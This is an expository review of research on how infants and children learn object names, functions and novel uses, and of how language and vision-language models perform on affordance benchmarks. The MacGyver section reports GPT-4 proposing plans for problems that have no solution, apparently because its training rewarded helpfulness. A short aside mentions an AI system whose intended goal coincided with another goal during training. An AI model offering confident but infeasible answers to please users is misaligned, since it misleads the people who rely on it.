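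The experimenters taught four words to twelve 17-month-olds in weekly 12-minute play sessions over seven weeks. Two "kivs", for example, had different shapes and colours, but both cut Play-Doh. Midway through, the experimenter produced a third object with the shape of one kiv and the colour of the other, tried to cut with it, and explained that it wasn't a kiv because it couldn't cut. Twelve other infants played with the same objects for the same time, but nobody named the objects or showed the infants what the objects did.

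In the eighth week, the researchers tested both groups on the trained words. In the ninth, they used objects, words and functions new to all the infants. On each of eight trials, the experimenter named a standard object and showed its function, then silently demonstrated whether each of three candidates could do the same thing. One candidate matched the standard only in function, one only in shape and one only in colour, so random choices would pick the functional match 33.3% of the time.

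| Percentage of choices by function | Trained infants | Control infants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained words | 57.4 | 37.9 |
| Wholly new words and objects | 57.7 | 40.0 |

The trained infants were well above chance on both tests, and the controls weren't reliably above chance on either. The second test matters more because the infants could have passed the first by learning something about four particular words, but on the second they had to apply what they had learned about names in general. Zuniga-Montanez and her colleagues conclude that function isn't too hard for infants to grasp, and that infants usually extend names by shape because it is easier to perceive.

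With only twelve infants in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain; the gap on new objects was 17.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 29. The control infants also heard no names during the seven weeks, so the result could reflect a more general interest in things that work rather than learning about names. An infant who had come to enjoy the demonstrations might have handed over the working object whatever the experimenter called it. The infants watched each candidate succeed or fail, whereas the older children in 1995 had to infer what an object could do from its looks.

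The training also didn't help the infants learn words at home. By their parents' count, the trained infants' vocabularies grew from about 56 words to 136 and the controls' from about 45 to 104, but the difference between the groups wasn't reliable. The 2002 shape training, by contrast, had produced a gain. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that this time the controls had already begun to favour shape on their own, and that for most things an infant handles, either shape or function is enough to find the right name.

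Infants don't learn every bias they are taught. An earlier study elsewhere used very similar training but failed to teach 15- to 20-month-olds to extend names by material. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues attribute the failure to experience: infants meet few things whose names depend on material, so nothing outside the laboratory reinforces the training. Comparing two small studies can't establish this, but the explanation fits the view that children learn to extend names by whatever has worked for the names around them.

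Since spoons are nearly all spoon-shaped, an infant who names by shape and one who names by function will agree about almost every spoon in the house. Hearing them use the word correctly doesn't tell a parent which rule they follow. Slippers in the shape of rabbits would. In the same way, a language model that recalls uses and one that infers them will agree about towels, and only something like Erik's shirt can separate them. (A system whose intended goal coincided with some other goal throughout its training presents the same difficulty.)

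### Shape bias in models

Most research on shape bias in machines sets shape against texture instead of function. The usual test uses altered pictures, for example one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the standard measure:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) is the number of pictures that a model classifies by shape and N(texture) the number that it classifies by texture. A model that answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 20/80, or 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers of the time leaned towards texture, whereas people leaned towards shape. The measure has a flaw, because in some of the standard pictures traces of the second object's outline survive in what is supposed to be pure texture.

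Language seems to move models towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks relied mainly on texture in such pictures, while networks trained with guidance from language relied on it much less. But these tests ask a model to recognise familiar categories. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) contrasts this with tests of children, which start with a new object and a new name.

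Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can be given the children's version of the task. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) showed three of these models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. In this and two similar tasks, the models generally preferred shape to colour. When the researchers described the objects in words instead, the preference was usually weaker and shifted towards whichever feature the description mentioned first, so the models were partly generalising from the wording. Allen and colleagues point out that this could be reasonable, since speakers often put the most informative word first. Choosing shape over colour is also a weak test of shape bias, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination* warns about earlier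 findings in networks.

The best recent test, *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), covers many more kinds of change. The researchers generated pictures of 90 familiar, hybrid and invented objects and gave each object a made-up name. They then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for instance by deforming the object's shape, removing parts or changing its texture, which produced 19,176 images. Five models and 30 adults saw an original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. The adults gave 2,400 ratings.

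Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape generally lowered both people's and models' ratings most, while changing colour or texture usually had much less effect. However, the models gave altered objects much higher ratings than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, but most models still gave between 4 and 6. Part of this gap may come from a tendency to give high ratings whatever the pictures show. When the researchers showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of entirely different objects, it still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. Qwen2-VL is a small model, and none of the five tested is close to the best of late 2026. The researchers also judged 18% of a sample of 100 altered pictures to be flawed.

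Tür and colleagues never told the models or the people what any of the objects did, so their results are evidence about shape bias but not about function bias. Removing a part usually changes both an object's outline and what somebody could do with it, so a rater who cared only about shape and one who cared only about use could reject the same picture. The 1995 design would separate the two biases. A researcher could show a model the same invented object in two conversations, demonstrate a different use in each, and then ask which of a fixed set of new objects share its name. A model that generalises only by shape would give the same answers both times.

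## How children learn what an object is for and find new uses

In an experiment by Kemler Nelson and colleagues, four-year-olds who learned the name of an unfamiliar artefact were more likely to try to find out its function than those who heard an irrelevant fact about it. Once children know what objects are for, this knowledge affects which ones they reach for. This usually helps, because someone who wants to dry off and knows that towels are for drying doesn't need to examine other objects. But it can also stop people from noticing that something else, such as a shirt, would do.

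### Learning a function from one demonstration

In *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, Casler and Kelemen (2005) tested how quickly children learn what a tool is for. An experimenter showed each child two unfamiliar tools that looked different but worked equally well. She turned on a light by pushing one of them into a slot in a box. She never used the other tool, but the child pushed it into a similar slot in another box. She also held the tools end to end to show that their ends were the same size. She then asked which tool the child needed to turn on the light and which to crush a cracker, and asked again one to three days later.

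In *Reasoning about artifacts at 24 months*, Casler and Kelemen (2007) gave a simpler version to children who had just turned two. The tasks were ringing a bell and crushing dried pasta. The table combines the two studies and gives the percentage of times children chose the tool they had seen in use. Guessing would score 50%.

| Average age | For the task they had seen | For a new task |
|---|---|---|
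| 24 months | 75 | 71 |
| 31 months | 77 | 31 |
| 43 months | 86 | 34 |
| 51 months | 86 | 23 |

The youngest children remembered for several days what the tool did, but they also used it for the other task, crushing a cracker. From about two and a half, children mostly avoided using it for crushing, although it would have worked just as well. Their rate of using it at 43 months, 34%, was not reliably below chance. These older children also expected other people to choose as they did, giving much the same answers when the experimenter asked which tool an absent teacher would need.

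Simple copying doesn't explain these results, because when the experimenter chose one of two crayons to colour in a triangle, 88% of the 31-month-olds then chose the other. Convenience doesn't explain them either. In another experiment from 2005, four- and five-year-olds chose the tool they had seen in use more than three-quarters of the time, even when the alternative was closer, easier to unpack or a more familiar colour. But for a new task, they chose it about half the time, while adults chose it only 13% of the time. Casler and Kelemen think that eight similar questions in one sitting made the children switch answers. Children may also believe less firmly than adults that each tool has one job.

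Children here learn a tool's function rather than its affordances, and what they learn depends partly on who teaches them. In *One Function One Tool?* (Tran, Esseily and colleagues, 2021), four-year-olds watched somebody use a new tool and then had to do a different job. They tended to pick another tool if the demonstrator had spoken their own language, but not if she had spoken a foreign one. That makes sense if children are learning a custom of their community, since what a tool can physically do doesn't depend on the language of the person holding it.

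### What the maker had in mind

A child who learns what objects are for by watching people could be misled, because people often use things for purposes their makers never considered. In an example from a 1999 study by Kelemen, somebody makes an object for stretching clothes, but its owner uses it every day to exercise a bad back. Adults generally say such an object is still for what its maker intended. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of thinking the design stance. People who take it also use the maker's purpose to explain an object's shape and material.

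Kemler Nelson, Holt and Egan (2004), in *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer And Reason About Design Intentions*, looked for signs of the design stance in children aged two to four by showing them familiar kinds of object that didn't work. Some looked accidentally damaged, while others had features that looked deliberate but made them useless. Kelemen, Seston and Saint Georges (2012), in *The Designing Mind*, give an example from an earlier study with four-year-olds, which compared a cup with a broken side and base to a cup-shaped object with a metal-rimmed hole in its base. Neither would hold a drink, so a child who named objects only by what they afford would treat them alike. But children were more likely to give the usual name to the broken objects, even though nobody had told them how the objects got that way.

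*Was It Designed To Do That?* (Asher and Kemler Nelson, 2008) let three- and four-year-olds question adults about unfamiliar artefacts. When a child asked what something was, the adult showed either a function that explained the object's structure or a possible function that was unlikely to be its purpose. Children who saw the implausible function were more persistent in asking what the object did.

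Kelemen and colleagues argue that neither result proves that children were thinking about a designer. A child might recognise a cup despite the damage, or might expect people to use an object in a way that suits its parts. The researchers therefore asked children directly about the maker. An experimenter said that her friend Ben had made something for crushing popcorn, then brought out two tools, one with ridges that caught the popcorn. After trying both, the child said which one Ben had made for the job. Of 21 four-year-olds, 81% chose the better tool in at least three of four such problems, compared with 43% of 21 three-year-olds and about 31% expected from guessing. Videos showed that the three-year-olds had also found the better tools easier to use, but they didn't reliably connect this with what Ben had intended.

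A four-year-old could pass this test by choosing whichever tool worked better, without thinking about Ben. In a second experiment, the two tools worked equally well, but one had an extra part, such as a suction cup, that suggested another use. When asked which tool Ben had made, both age groups chose the plain one more often than chance would predict, while other children asked which tool was easier to use showed no preference. The effect was modest, with only 57% of the four-year-olds and 43% of the three-year-olds choosing the plain tool in at least three of the four problems.

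Kelemen and colleagues conclude that children understand design by about four. Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, put the age nearer six, relying partly on tests that set an object's original purpose against a new one. German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, give the example of an object that one person made to trap bugs and another now uses to collect raindrops. Adults mostly say it is for trapping bugs. In one study, five-year-olds chose the original and the new function equally often in such cases. Four-year-olds in Kelemen's 1999 study chose the original function 61% of the time, compared with 86% for adults.

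Defeyter and German suggest two reasons why children might come to understand design late. Children often see people using things but rarely see anyone invent them. Thinking about design also means keeping track of two people's aims at once, because the inventor intends a later user to be able to do something with the object.

The two sides may be measuring different abilities. The popcorn crushers had physical clues to the maker's purpose and no rival purpose, whereas the bug trap has a current user whose purpose competes with the maker's. A four-year-old could understand that makers have purposes without thinking that these outweigh other people's. Similarly, Defeyter and German accept that an early understanding may exist but be too fragile to affect how children solve problems.

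### How a known function can hide a use

In a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people have to fix a candle to a wall so that it can burn, using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People are less likely to think of this, and take longer, when the tacks are in the box than when the box is empty. The box can support a candle either way, but the tacks draw attention to its function as a container. This mistake is called functional fixedness, and GPT-3.5 seemed to make it when it rejected the swimming cap as a way to carry water.

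German and Defeyter adapted the problem for 60 children aged five to seven. Each child had to help Bobo, a toy bear 10 cm tall, reach a toy on a shelf 30 cm up. A tower of Bobo's four bricks was too low unless the child turned a wooden box upside down and built on top of it. The bricks and some other small objects started inside the box for half of the children and beside it for the other half. The times in the table are averages for the children who used the box as a support.

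| Age | Used the box: objects inside | Used the box: objects beside | Time: objects inside | Time: objects beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 44.5 s | 55.8 s |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | 113.8 s | 50.7 s |
| 7 | 40% | 89% | 115.3 s | 28.9 s |

When the box was empty, older children were faster than five-year-olds. When it was full, they were much slower than the five-year-olds, who took about as long either way. Each group had only about ten children, so the percentages are rough. But German and Defeyter also report two replications with 100 children in total. In these, 18% of seven-year-olds used the box when they had seen it full and 89% when they hadn't, compared with 64% and 65% of five-year-olds.

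Seven-year-olds have had two more years than five-year-olds of putting things into boxes, so the difference might come from habit. Defeyter and German tested this with tools that none of the children had seen before. They asked 120 children to free a toy animal from the middle of a clear tube, which they could do by pushing it out with a long stick. Half of the children had first seen the stick make a cup light up or a box play a note, and all of these children could say what it was for. Among the children who had seen this, 75% of the five-year-olds tried the stick first, compared with 35% of the six-year-olds and 40% of the seven-year-olds. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 75%, 95% and 80%. Years of habit can't explain why the older children did worse after a demonstration, because they had known the stick for only a few minutes.

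Defeyter and German's explanation is that older children have adopted the design stance. A five-year-old treats making light as one of many things somebody might want to do with the stick, whereas a seven-year-old treats it as what the stick is for and organises her other knowledge of the stick around it. Something similar may happen with Duncker's box. A container has to open and shut, while a support has to be flat and sturdy. Somebody who is thinking of the box as a container has no reason to consider how flat it is, so she doesn't notice that it affords support, even though she can see that it is flat.

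The uses children suggest for a brick fit this explanation. Seven-year-olds tend to start with building a house and go on to a wall, a school and a castle. Five-year-olds also tend to mention building, but are then more likely to suggest something quite different, such as stopping a door from blowing closed.

The design stance may not be the whole explanation. Defeyter and German acknowledge that Kelemen found no correlation between children's understanding of design and their functional fixedness. Calling five-year-olds immune to functional fixedness is also too strong. In a version of the experiment with ordinary pencils and straws, 80% chose the right tool first when they hadn't just seen its function, compared with 60% when they had. That difference wasn't statistically reliable, but with 20 children in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

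Chimpanzees present another difficulty, because they probably don't think about designers. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, Ebel, Völter and colleagues (2024) let eight chimpanzees drink juice through a hose, then gave them a tube with food inside that they could push out with the same hose. These chimpanzees took longer to get the food out than eight others that had only explored the hose, and the difference remained nine months later. Six of the eight sucked on the dry hose, compared with one in the other group, so some may simply have been repeating an old action. Ebel and colleagues point out that a similar conflict between an old action and a new one could contribute to functional fixedness in people.

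### Mechanical reasoning without knowledge of functions

Munoz Rubke et al. (2018) describe functional fixedness as knowledge of a tool's function interfering with the mechanical knowledge that people use to find other uses for it. If these are different kinds of knowledge, it should be possible to have one without the other.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. Defeyter and German cite patients who can no longer say what familiar objects such as spoons are for, but can still work out which of several unfamiliar objects would lift a weight.

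Remigereau, Roy and colleagues (2016), in *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge*, looked for a similar separation in 85 healthy children aged 6 to 14. The children used ten familiar tools, such as a key and a screwdriver. To test mechanical problem solving, they also had to use rods of different lengths and stiffness to get a small cube or bead out of each of three clear boxes. Finally, they looked at a picture of each familiar tool and chose which of four other objects had the same function.

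Mechanical problem solving and knowledge of functions were only weakly correlated (0.14, not statistically significant). Children's skill in using the familiar tools correlated at 0.21 with mechanical problem solving and at 0.05 with knowledge of functions. Remigereau and colleagues conclude that mechanical reasoning contributes more to everyday tool use than knowledge of functions does. They point out that to use a bottle opener, a person has to know which part to put against the bottle and how to move it, as well as that it removes caps.

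The correlation of 0.21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because older children did better on both tests. Age had a correlation of 0.30 with tool use and 0.52 with mechanical problem solving. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable gives

(0.21 − 0.30 × 0.52) / √[(1 − 0.30²)(1 − 0.52²)] ≈ 0.07

so little of the relationship is left among children of the same age. Remigereau and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that took age into account, in which mechanical problem solving did predict whether a child used all ten tools correctly. But after a penalty for complexity, this model was only slightly better than one with no predictors. The tool-use test was also too easy to reveal much, with average scores between 8.3 and 9.7 out of ten in every age group. The study therefore can't establish what everyday tool use depends on, although the weak link between mechanical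 skill and knowledge of functions is consistent with the dementia cases.

### Choosing a hook and making one

Mechanical knowledge isn't always enough to find a new solution, even when no familiar function gets in the way. In a task adapted from studies of birds, a small bucket with a sticker in it stands at the bottom of a tall, clear tube. The child has a straight pipe cleaner and needs to bend one end into a hook to lift the bucket by its handle. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn’t child’s play*, found that four- to seven-year-olds chose a hook when offered ready-made tools, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one. According to *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, almost all three- and four-year-olds fail, and about half of children between five and eight succeed.

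From about age three, children can generally make and use a hook after watching an adult bend one, so a lack of dexterity doesn't explain why they struggle to invent one themselves. They also know that the material bends and keeps its shape, and *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* notes that children still failed after researchers let them practise bending it. The University of Birmingham reports that four- to seven-year-olds still found such tasks very difficult when researchers prompted them to try different strategies and gave them extra time to plan. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* describes the same difficulty in Bushman children, who have more experience of making things for themselves than children who grow up surrounded by manufactured goods.

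What does help is seeing or using a hook first. Most four- and five-year-olds who had already used a ready-made hook were then able to make their own. *Children’s limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* compares this with tying shoelaces, which children may have the motor skills to do but are unlikely to work out without help. *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* attributes the difficulty to retrieving the relevant knowledge and putting it together. The child knows that pipe cleaners bend, that hooks catch handles and that the bucket has a handle, but nothing in the problem tells her to combine these facts. (Some crows and parrots have solved the same task.)

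Children therefore get better at making hooks during the same years that they find it harder to ignore a box's function. A five-year-old may readily turn Bobo's box over but not think to bend a straight pipe cleaner into a hook. Finding a new use for an existing object and thinking of an object that doesn't exist yet seem to be different skills, and success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other.

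### What people need in order to have an affordance

A four-year-old who chooses a hooked wire over a straight one knows that a hook can lift a bucket by its handle, even if she would never have thought to make one. A patient with semantic dementia may be unable to say what anything in the room is for, but if he picks the right object for lifting a weight, he knows what it affords. People can therefore know an affordance without being able to invent the tool or say what it is for. At a minimum, they should be able to judge from an object's physical properties whether it would work for a particular task, as both the child and the patient can.

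Most adults can do much more. They remember what they have learned, apply it to objects of a different colour or shape, and sometimes, though not reliably, think of a new use without a hint. Someone who fails to solve Duncker's problem would agree at once that a tack box can support a candle if another person pointed it out. Erik might walk home with wet feet because he never thought of his shirt, although he would have known that it could dry them if anyone had asked. It would therefore be unreasonable to treat one overlooked use as proof that a language model lacks the knowledge. But a model that chooses correctly from a short list has only done what the four-year-old does when she picks out the hook.

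## Whether models recall uses or infer them from physical properties

A model that picks Erik's shirt from a list may be recalling a use or inferring one. A test that names its objects can't easily distinguish the two, and most tests name them, although some make simple recall less useful by changing the context or the object's condition.

### Fifteen actions in context

In *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object from existing text. The sentence matters because a person can roll an apple that grew on a tree but not an apple logo, so a model that uses only the word "apple" will sometimes be wrong. Trained annotators judged whether a person could do each of 15 things with the object, such as lift it, sit on it, pour from it or type on it.

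The models date from 2024 or earlier. Among those that answered yes or no in words, the best text-only model, Falcon-40B, scored 43%, or 47% after seeing five worked examples. GPT-3.5 scored 41%, or 44% with the examples. Two much smaller and older models, RoBERTa and BART, scored 64% and 65% after extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The scoring probably explains some of this gap. A model gets credit for a correct action only if it rates that action above every action the annotators ruled out. RoBERTa and BART score each action on a continuous scale, but a chatbot's yes counts as 1 and its no as 0. Suppose an object affords two of the 15 actions, which is about average, and a chatbot says yes to both but also to one wrong action. All three actions tie at 1, so the chatbot gets no credit, although it answered 14 of the 15 questions correctly.

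Human performance is also hard to compare. Three postgraduate students matched the annotators' majority answer 88% of the time on average, but the researchers scored each yes-or-no answer separately and used only examples on which the annotators had largely agreed. On the examples that divided the annotators, the students mostly felt that the sentence didn't contain enough information.

The models' mistakes are more revealing than their scores because they are what one would expect from a model that follows associations between words. For "table salt", one of the smaller models ranked sitting first, apparently because of the word "table". For "the window sill", the top actions were looking through it and watching it.

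Pictures helped somewhat. The sentences came without photographs, so Adak and colleagues either retrieved similar pictures from a collection or had an image generator draw the scene. FLAN-T5-XXL scored 33% on text alone, while a vision-language model built on it scored 45% with generated pictures, and 53% after five worked examples. Combining RoBERTa's scores with an image model's raised its result from 64% to 79%. But doing the same with BART slightly lowered its result, and some vision-language models did worse than Falcon-40B without pictures.

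### Improvising with named objects

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) made recall less useful in a different way. The researchers had GPT-4 write an everyday problem, add a detail about an object that ruled out the earlier solution, and then add objects that were probably no help. Human checkers kept 1,683 problems, of which 1,306 have a solution. Of the solvable problems, 82% require using an object unconventionally.

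In one problem, someone in a hotel room wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave. The available objects include an iron, a kettle, foil and a hairdryer, and the iron must not touch the pizza. People solved this by wrapping the pizza in foil and ironing it. GPT-4 suggested wrapping it in foil and holding it over steam from the kettle, which the researchers considered less efficient.

Human judges found that GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 18.9% of the solvable problems and an infeasible one to 37.5%. Tian and colleagues examined 200 of the infeasible answers. The most common error, at 42.4%, was using an object in a way it doesn't afford, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glass. Another answer proposed putting a shoe box inside a DVD case.

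The researchers also compared seven models with 252 people on 323 of the problems. A single person's answer was right 65.1% of the time. Most models scored between 35% and 42%, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better but still fell short of people. On solvable problems, however, people were on average slightly worse than GPT-4 at finding a solution that worked, perhaps because of functional fixedness. GPT-4 lost this advantage on unsolvable problems, where it usually proposed a solution anyway.

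Knowing what objects afford includes recognising when nothing in the room will do the job. However, Tian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's overconfidence may come partly from training that rewarded it for being helpful. A model that can identify when an object won't work could still offer a plan because the user asked for one.

GPT-4 also had some knowledge that it didn't use at first. When the researchers told it to check whether each step of its solution was physically possible, the share of infeasible solutions fell by 9.7 percentage points. Asking it to first list what each object could do reduced that share by only 4.3 points, but produced more efficient solutions. Two weaker models, Claude 2 and a small Llama 2, didn't benefit from checking their steps.

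### Twenty questions about a hidden object

Newer models do better with named objects. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, for instance, GPT-4o did almost as well as people at choosing substitutes from a list. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game of Twenty Questions to test what models can do without the object's name.

Each of the 1,009 games has a hidden object and a list of eight candidate affordances, one of them correct. If the object is a knife, the answer might be "pierce through". The model asks yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size or surface. It may ask whether the object is metal but not whether people cut with it. A second model, Qwen3-14B, rejects forbidden questions and answers the others from a written description of the object. The first model can ask up to 20 questions and make its one guess at any time. Guessing at random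 would succeed 12.5% of the time.

The researchers left out uses that players could not discover by asking about an object's material or shape. For example, a microwave oven heats food with a component inside it, so a player who learned that it was a metal box with a glass door could not infer that use.

To measure how useful each question was, Jiang and colleagues chose ten representative objects for each affordance. After every answer, they counted how many of these objects still fitted all the answers so far. Let bₜ(a) be affordance a's share of the remaining objects after question t. The information gain from that question is

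gainₜ = Σ bₜ(a) × log₂ [bₜ(a) / bₜ₋₁(a)]

where the sum runs over the eight candidates. Suppose all eight start with equal shares of 1/8, and an answer eliminates four of them and leaves the other four equal, with shares of 1/4. The gain is 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Three questions like this would reduce eight candidates to one.

A question can rule out many objects without narrowing down the affordance. If five of the ten objects for every affordance are smooth, learning that the hidden object is smooth eliminates 40 of the 80 objects, but each affordance still accounts for 1/8 of those left. A useful question must ask about a property that some of the candidate affordances need and others don't.

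The table gives results for people, some of the 15 models, and two simple programs that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison. The last column averages only the games the player won.

| Player | Games won | Turns in games won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
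| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% | 18.6 |
| Program that picks the most informative question | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Program that always asks the same 20 questions | 24.8% | 20.0 |

The human score comes from five volunteers who played 30% of the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 came out in 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

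Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro won almost four times as many games as random guessing would. It could not have done this by looking up the object's name. It may have relied on more general stored knowledge, such as that thin, rigid, pointed things pierce, but people rely on such knowledge too. Applying it to an object one can't identify counts here as inference from properties.

### What the name adds

For 295 of the games, Jiang and colleagues gave models the object's name and had them choose from the eight affordances without asking questions. Models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far higher than on the same games with the name hidden. The researchers conclude that models can answer from the name without considering the object's physical properties.

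Models can probably recall an object's uses from its name, but their higher scores when given the name don't prove that they did. Someone who hears "knife" knows at once that the object is thin, rigid and sharp, and can infer that it pierces. The name therefore gives a model the object's properties as well as its usual uses, and the model no longer needs to ask good questions about the object. A fairer comparison would give the model a full description of the object without its name and let it answer immediately. If it still did much worse than with the name, recall would be the most likely explanation.

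Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models won the original games by working out what the object was and then recalling its uses. They showed each of four models the questions and answers from 200 games it had won and told it to name the object. GPT-5 succeeded 9.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 5.5% and Qwen3-14B 3.5%. So the models rarely knew exactly what the object was, but they could still have won by recalling the uses of a similar object. For example, a model might have thought a skewer was a nail and recalled that nails pierce things.

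In a final check, the researchers changed the properties of the objects in 30 games. For example, they rewrote a bladed tool's material as soft and flexible. One of the wrong candidates then became the right answer, and the original answer stayed on the list as a distractor.

| Model | Won, original games | Won, altered games | Chose the original answer in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
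| GPT-5 | 43.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.7% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

With only 30 games, a difference of 13.3 points is four games, so most of the changes in success rate are too small to interpret. The last column shows that models seldom chose the object's usual use when its properties no longer allowed it, as one would expect if they were reasoning from the answers they had received.

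This only weakly tests whether models can avoid relying on recall, though, because they still weren't given the object's name. A description of something as long, soft and flexible doesn't suggest cutting. Recall would be much more likely to mislead a model if the researchers told it that the object was a knife with a soft rubber blade. In Glenberg and Robertson's example of glasses carved out of sponge, the name likewise suggests one answer and the material another. A model that usually got such cases right would be using properties even when recall suggested a different answer.

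### Poor questions or poor inference

A model can lose a game of Twenty Questions because it asks the wrong questions or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the answers. Jiang and colleagues found clear evidence that models ask the wrong questions. Models tended to ask about material first and then shape, and their first five questions were fairly informative. After that, the information gained from each question fell towards zero, although the models often kept asking for another ten turns or more.

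The program that always picked the most informative question won 51.2% of its games, more than any model, in under five turns. Its only information about objects was which properties the ten examples of each affordance had. This suggests that models could score much higher if they asked better questions. But the program still lost almost half its games, often because it chose the wrong candidate. Information gain measures how far an answer shifts the odds, and answers about an unusual object can shift them toward the wrong candidate.

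The models' poor questions may themselves reflect gaps in their knowledge of affordances, because a good question requires that knowledge. A player choosing between "sweep" and "hang from above" has to know that bristles matter for sweeping and a hook or loop for hanging. When the hypotheses were explicit, as in the game with the blicket machine, GPT-5 chose its tests about as efficiently as successful adults did. Its difficulty here may therefore lie partly in knowing which properties separate one use from another. People found this hard too. After about ten questions, they tended to guess among the two or three remaining candidates, and some said they couldn't think of a question to tell them apart.

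Models can also fail to infer the answer even when they have enough information, as in two games where the hidden object was a knife and the answer was "pierce through." DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough information after three questions but ran out of turns before guessing correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough after five and still guessed wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers could give models the questions and answers from games that people won and check whether the models reach the same conclusion.

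Models also did much worse on some affordances than on others. On average, the 15 models succeeded 55.2% of the time when the answer was conducting heat, which they could infer from the object being metal. They succeeded only 3.8% of the time when the answer was sinking in water, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so they evidently chose other candidates more often than chance would predict. Sinking depends on the object's material, whether it is hollow and whether it absorbs water. The closed-source models were better than the open ones at affordances that depend on several properties.

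Some features of the procedure may have lowered the scores. Models could use at most 512 tokens per turn, which left those designed to reason at length little room to do so. A model also lost the game if it asked three forbidden questions in a row. GPT-5 mini lost 36.4% of its games this way, and excluding those games raises its score from 22.8% to 35.8%. Most other models lost few games this way, and the same exclusion would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only to 47.5%.

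Qwen3-14B, which answered the questions, was also sometimes wrong. It agreed with human judges on 93.4% of a sample of 300 answers. If its errors were independent, a ten-question game would have about an even chance of containing at least one. However, when the researchers had GPT-5 answer instead, the scores of the six models they retested changed by at most 2.6 points.

### Giving models the missing rules

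If models don't know which properties an affordance requires, telling them should help. Jiang and colleagues tested this with KB-Anchored Rule Induction (KARI), which uses databases of everyday facts to generate a rule for each affordance. For example, the rule for piercing requires an object to have a part that is pointed, thin and rigid; tapered and metal; or cylindrical, metal and long.

Qwen3-14B wrote each rule in three rounds. It drafted the rule from a group of objects the databases listed as having the affordance. It then checked the rule against a second group, added an alternative for objects the rule had missed, and did the same with a third group. In each round, it also checked that the rule used words consistently, so that "metal" could describe a material but "cylinder" could not.

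This procedure only makes a rule broader. The model checks the rule only against objects that pierce, so alternatives that are too broad stay in the rule. A curtain rod, for example, is cylindrical, metal and long, but it isn't much use for piercing.

The rules raised the scores of the eight smallest open models by about 4 to 15 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from 18.4% to 31.3%. But they lowered GPT-5's score from 35.5% to 32.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 45.9% to 40.0%. The databases didn't cover every affordance, so only 67.4% of the games had a rule for the right answer. In those games, models improved by 17.7 points on average, while in the rest they did 25 points worse.

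This could mean that models can follow a rule linking properties to a use but often lack the rule, which would fit the 2019 study by Forbes and colleagues, in which BERT was poor at linking affordances to properties. But providing the rules also made models more likely to choose a candidate that had one. Without the rules, models chose such a candidate 55% to 57% of the time, close to the share of candidates that had a rule. With them, they did so 84% to 87% of the time. A model that ignored the rules' content and picked at random among the four or so candidates that had one would double its chance of being right whenever the correct answer was among them.

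The gains were largest, over 30 points, when only one wrong candidate had a rule, and shrank to about 8 to 12 points when five did. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the presence of a rule, which hinted that a candidate might be correct. The remaining gain is larger than a random guesser would get from that hint, so the content of the rules probably helped too. Giving models a rule for every candidate would remove the hint and show how much the content helps.

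### Which part of which object

A model may choose the right object without inferring its use from its physical properties. A key can cut parcel tape, but only with its tip, because the tip is hard and fairly sharp. *CreativityBench*, a set of about 14,000 text problems from May 2026, therefore requires a model to name both the object and the part to use.

The problems come from a database of 3,816 household objects. GPT-5.2 divided each object into parts, nearly seven on average, and listed each part's attributes. Some attributes are fixed, such as shape and stiffness, and others can change, such as whether the part is wet or full. GPT-5.2 then wrote down what each part affords and under what conditions. For example, a piece of glass can cut a softer material if someone breaks the glass first. The same object can appear in several states with different uses. An empty vacuum-cleaner bag can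 store things, and a full one can serve as a cushion.

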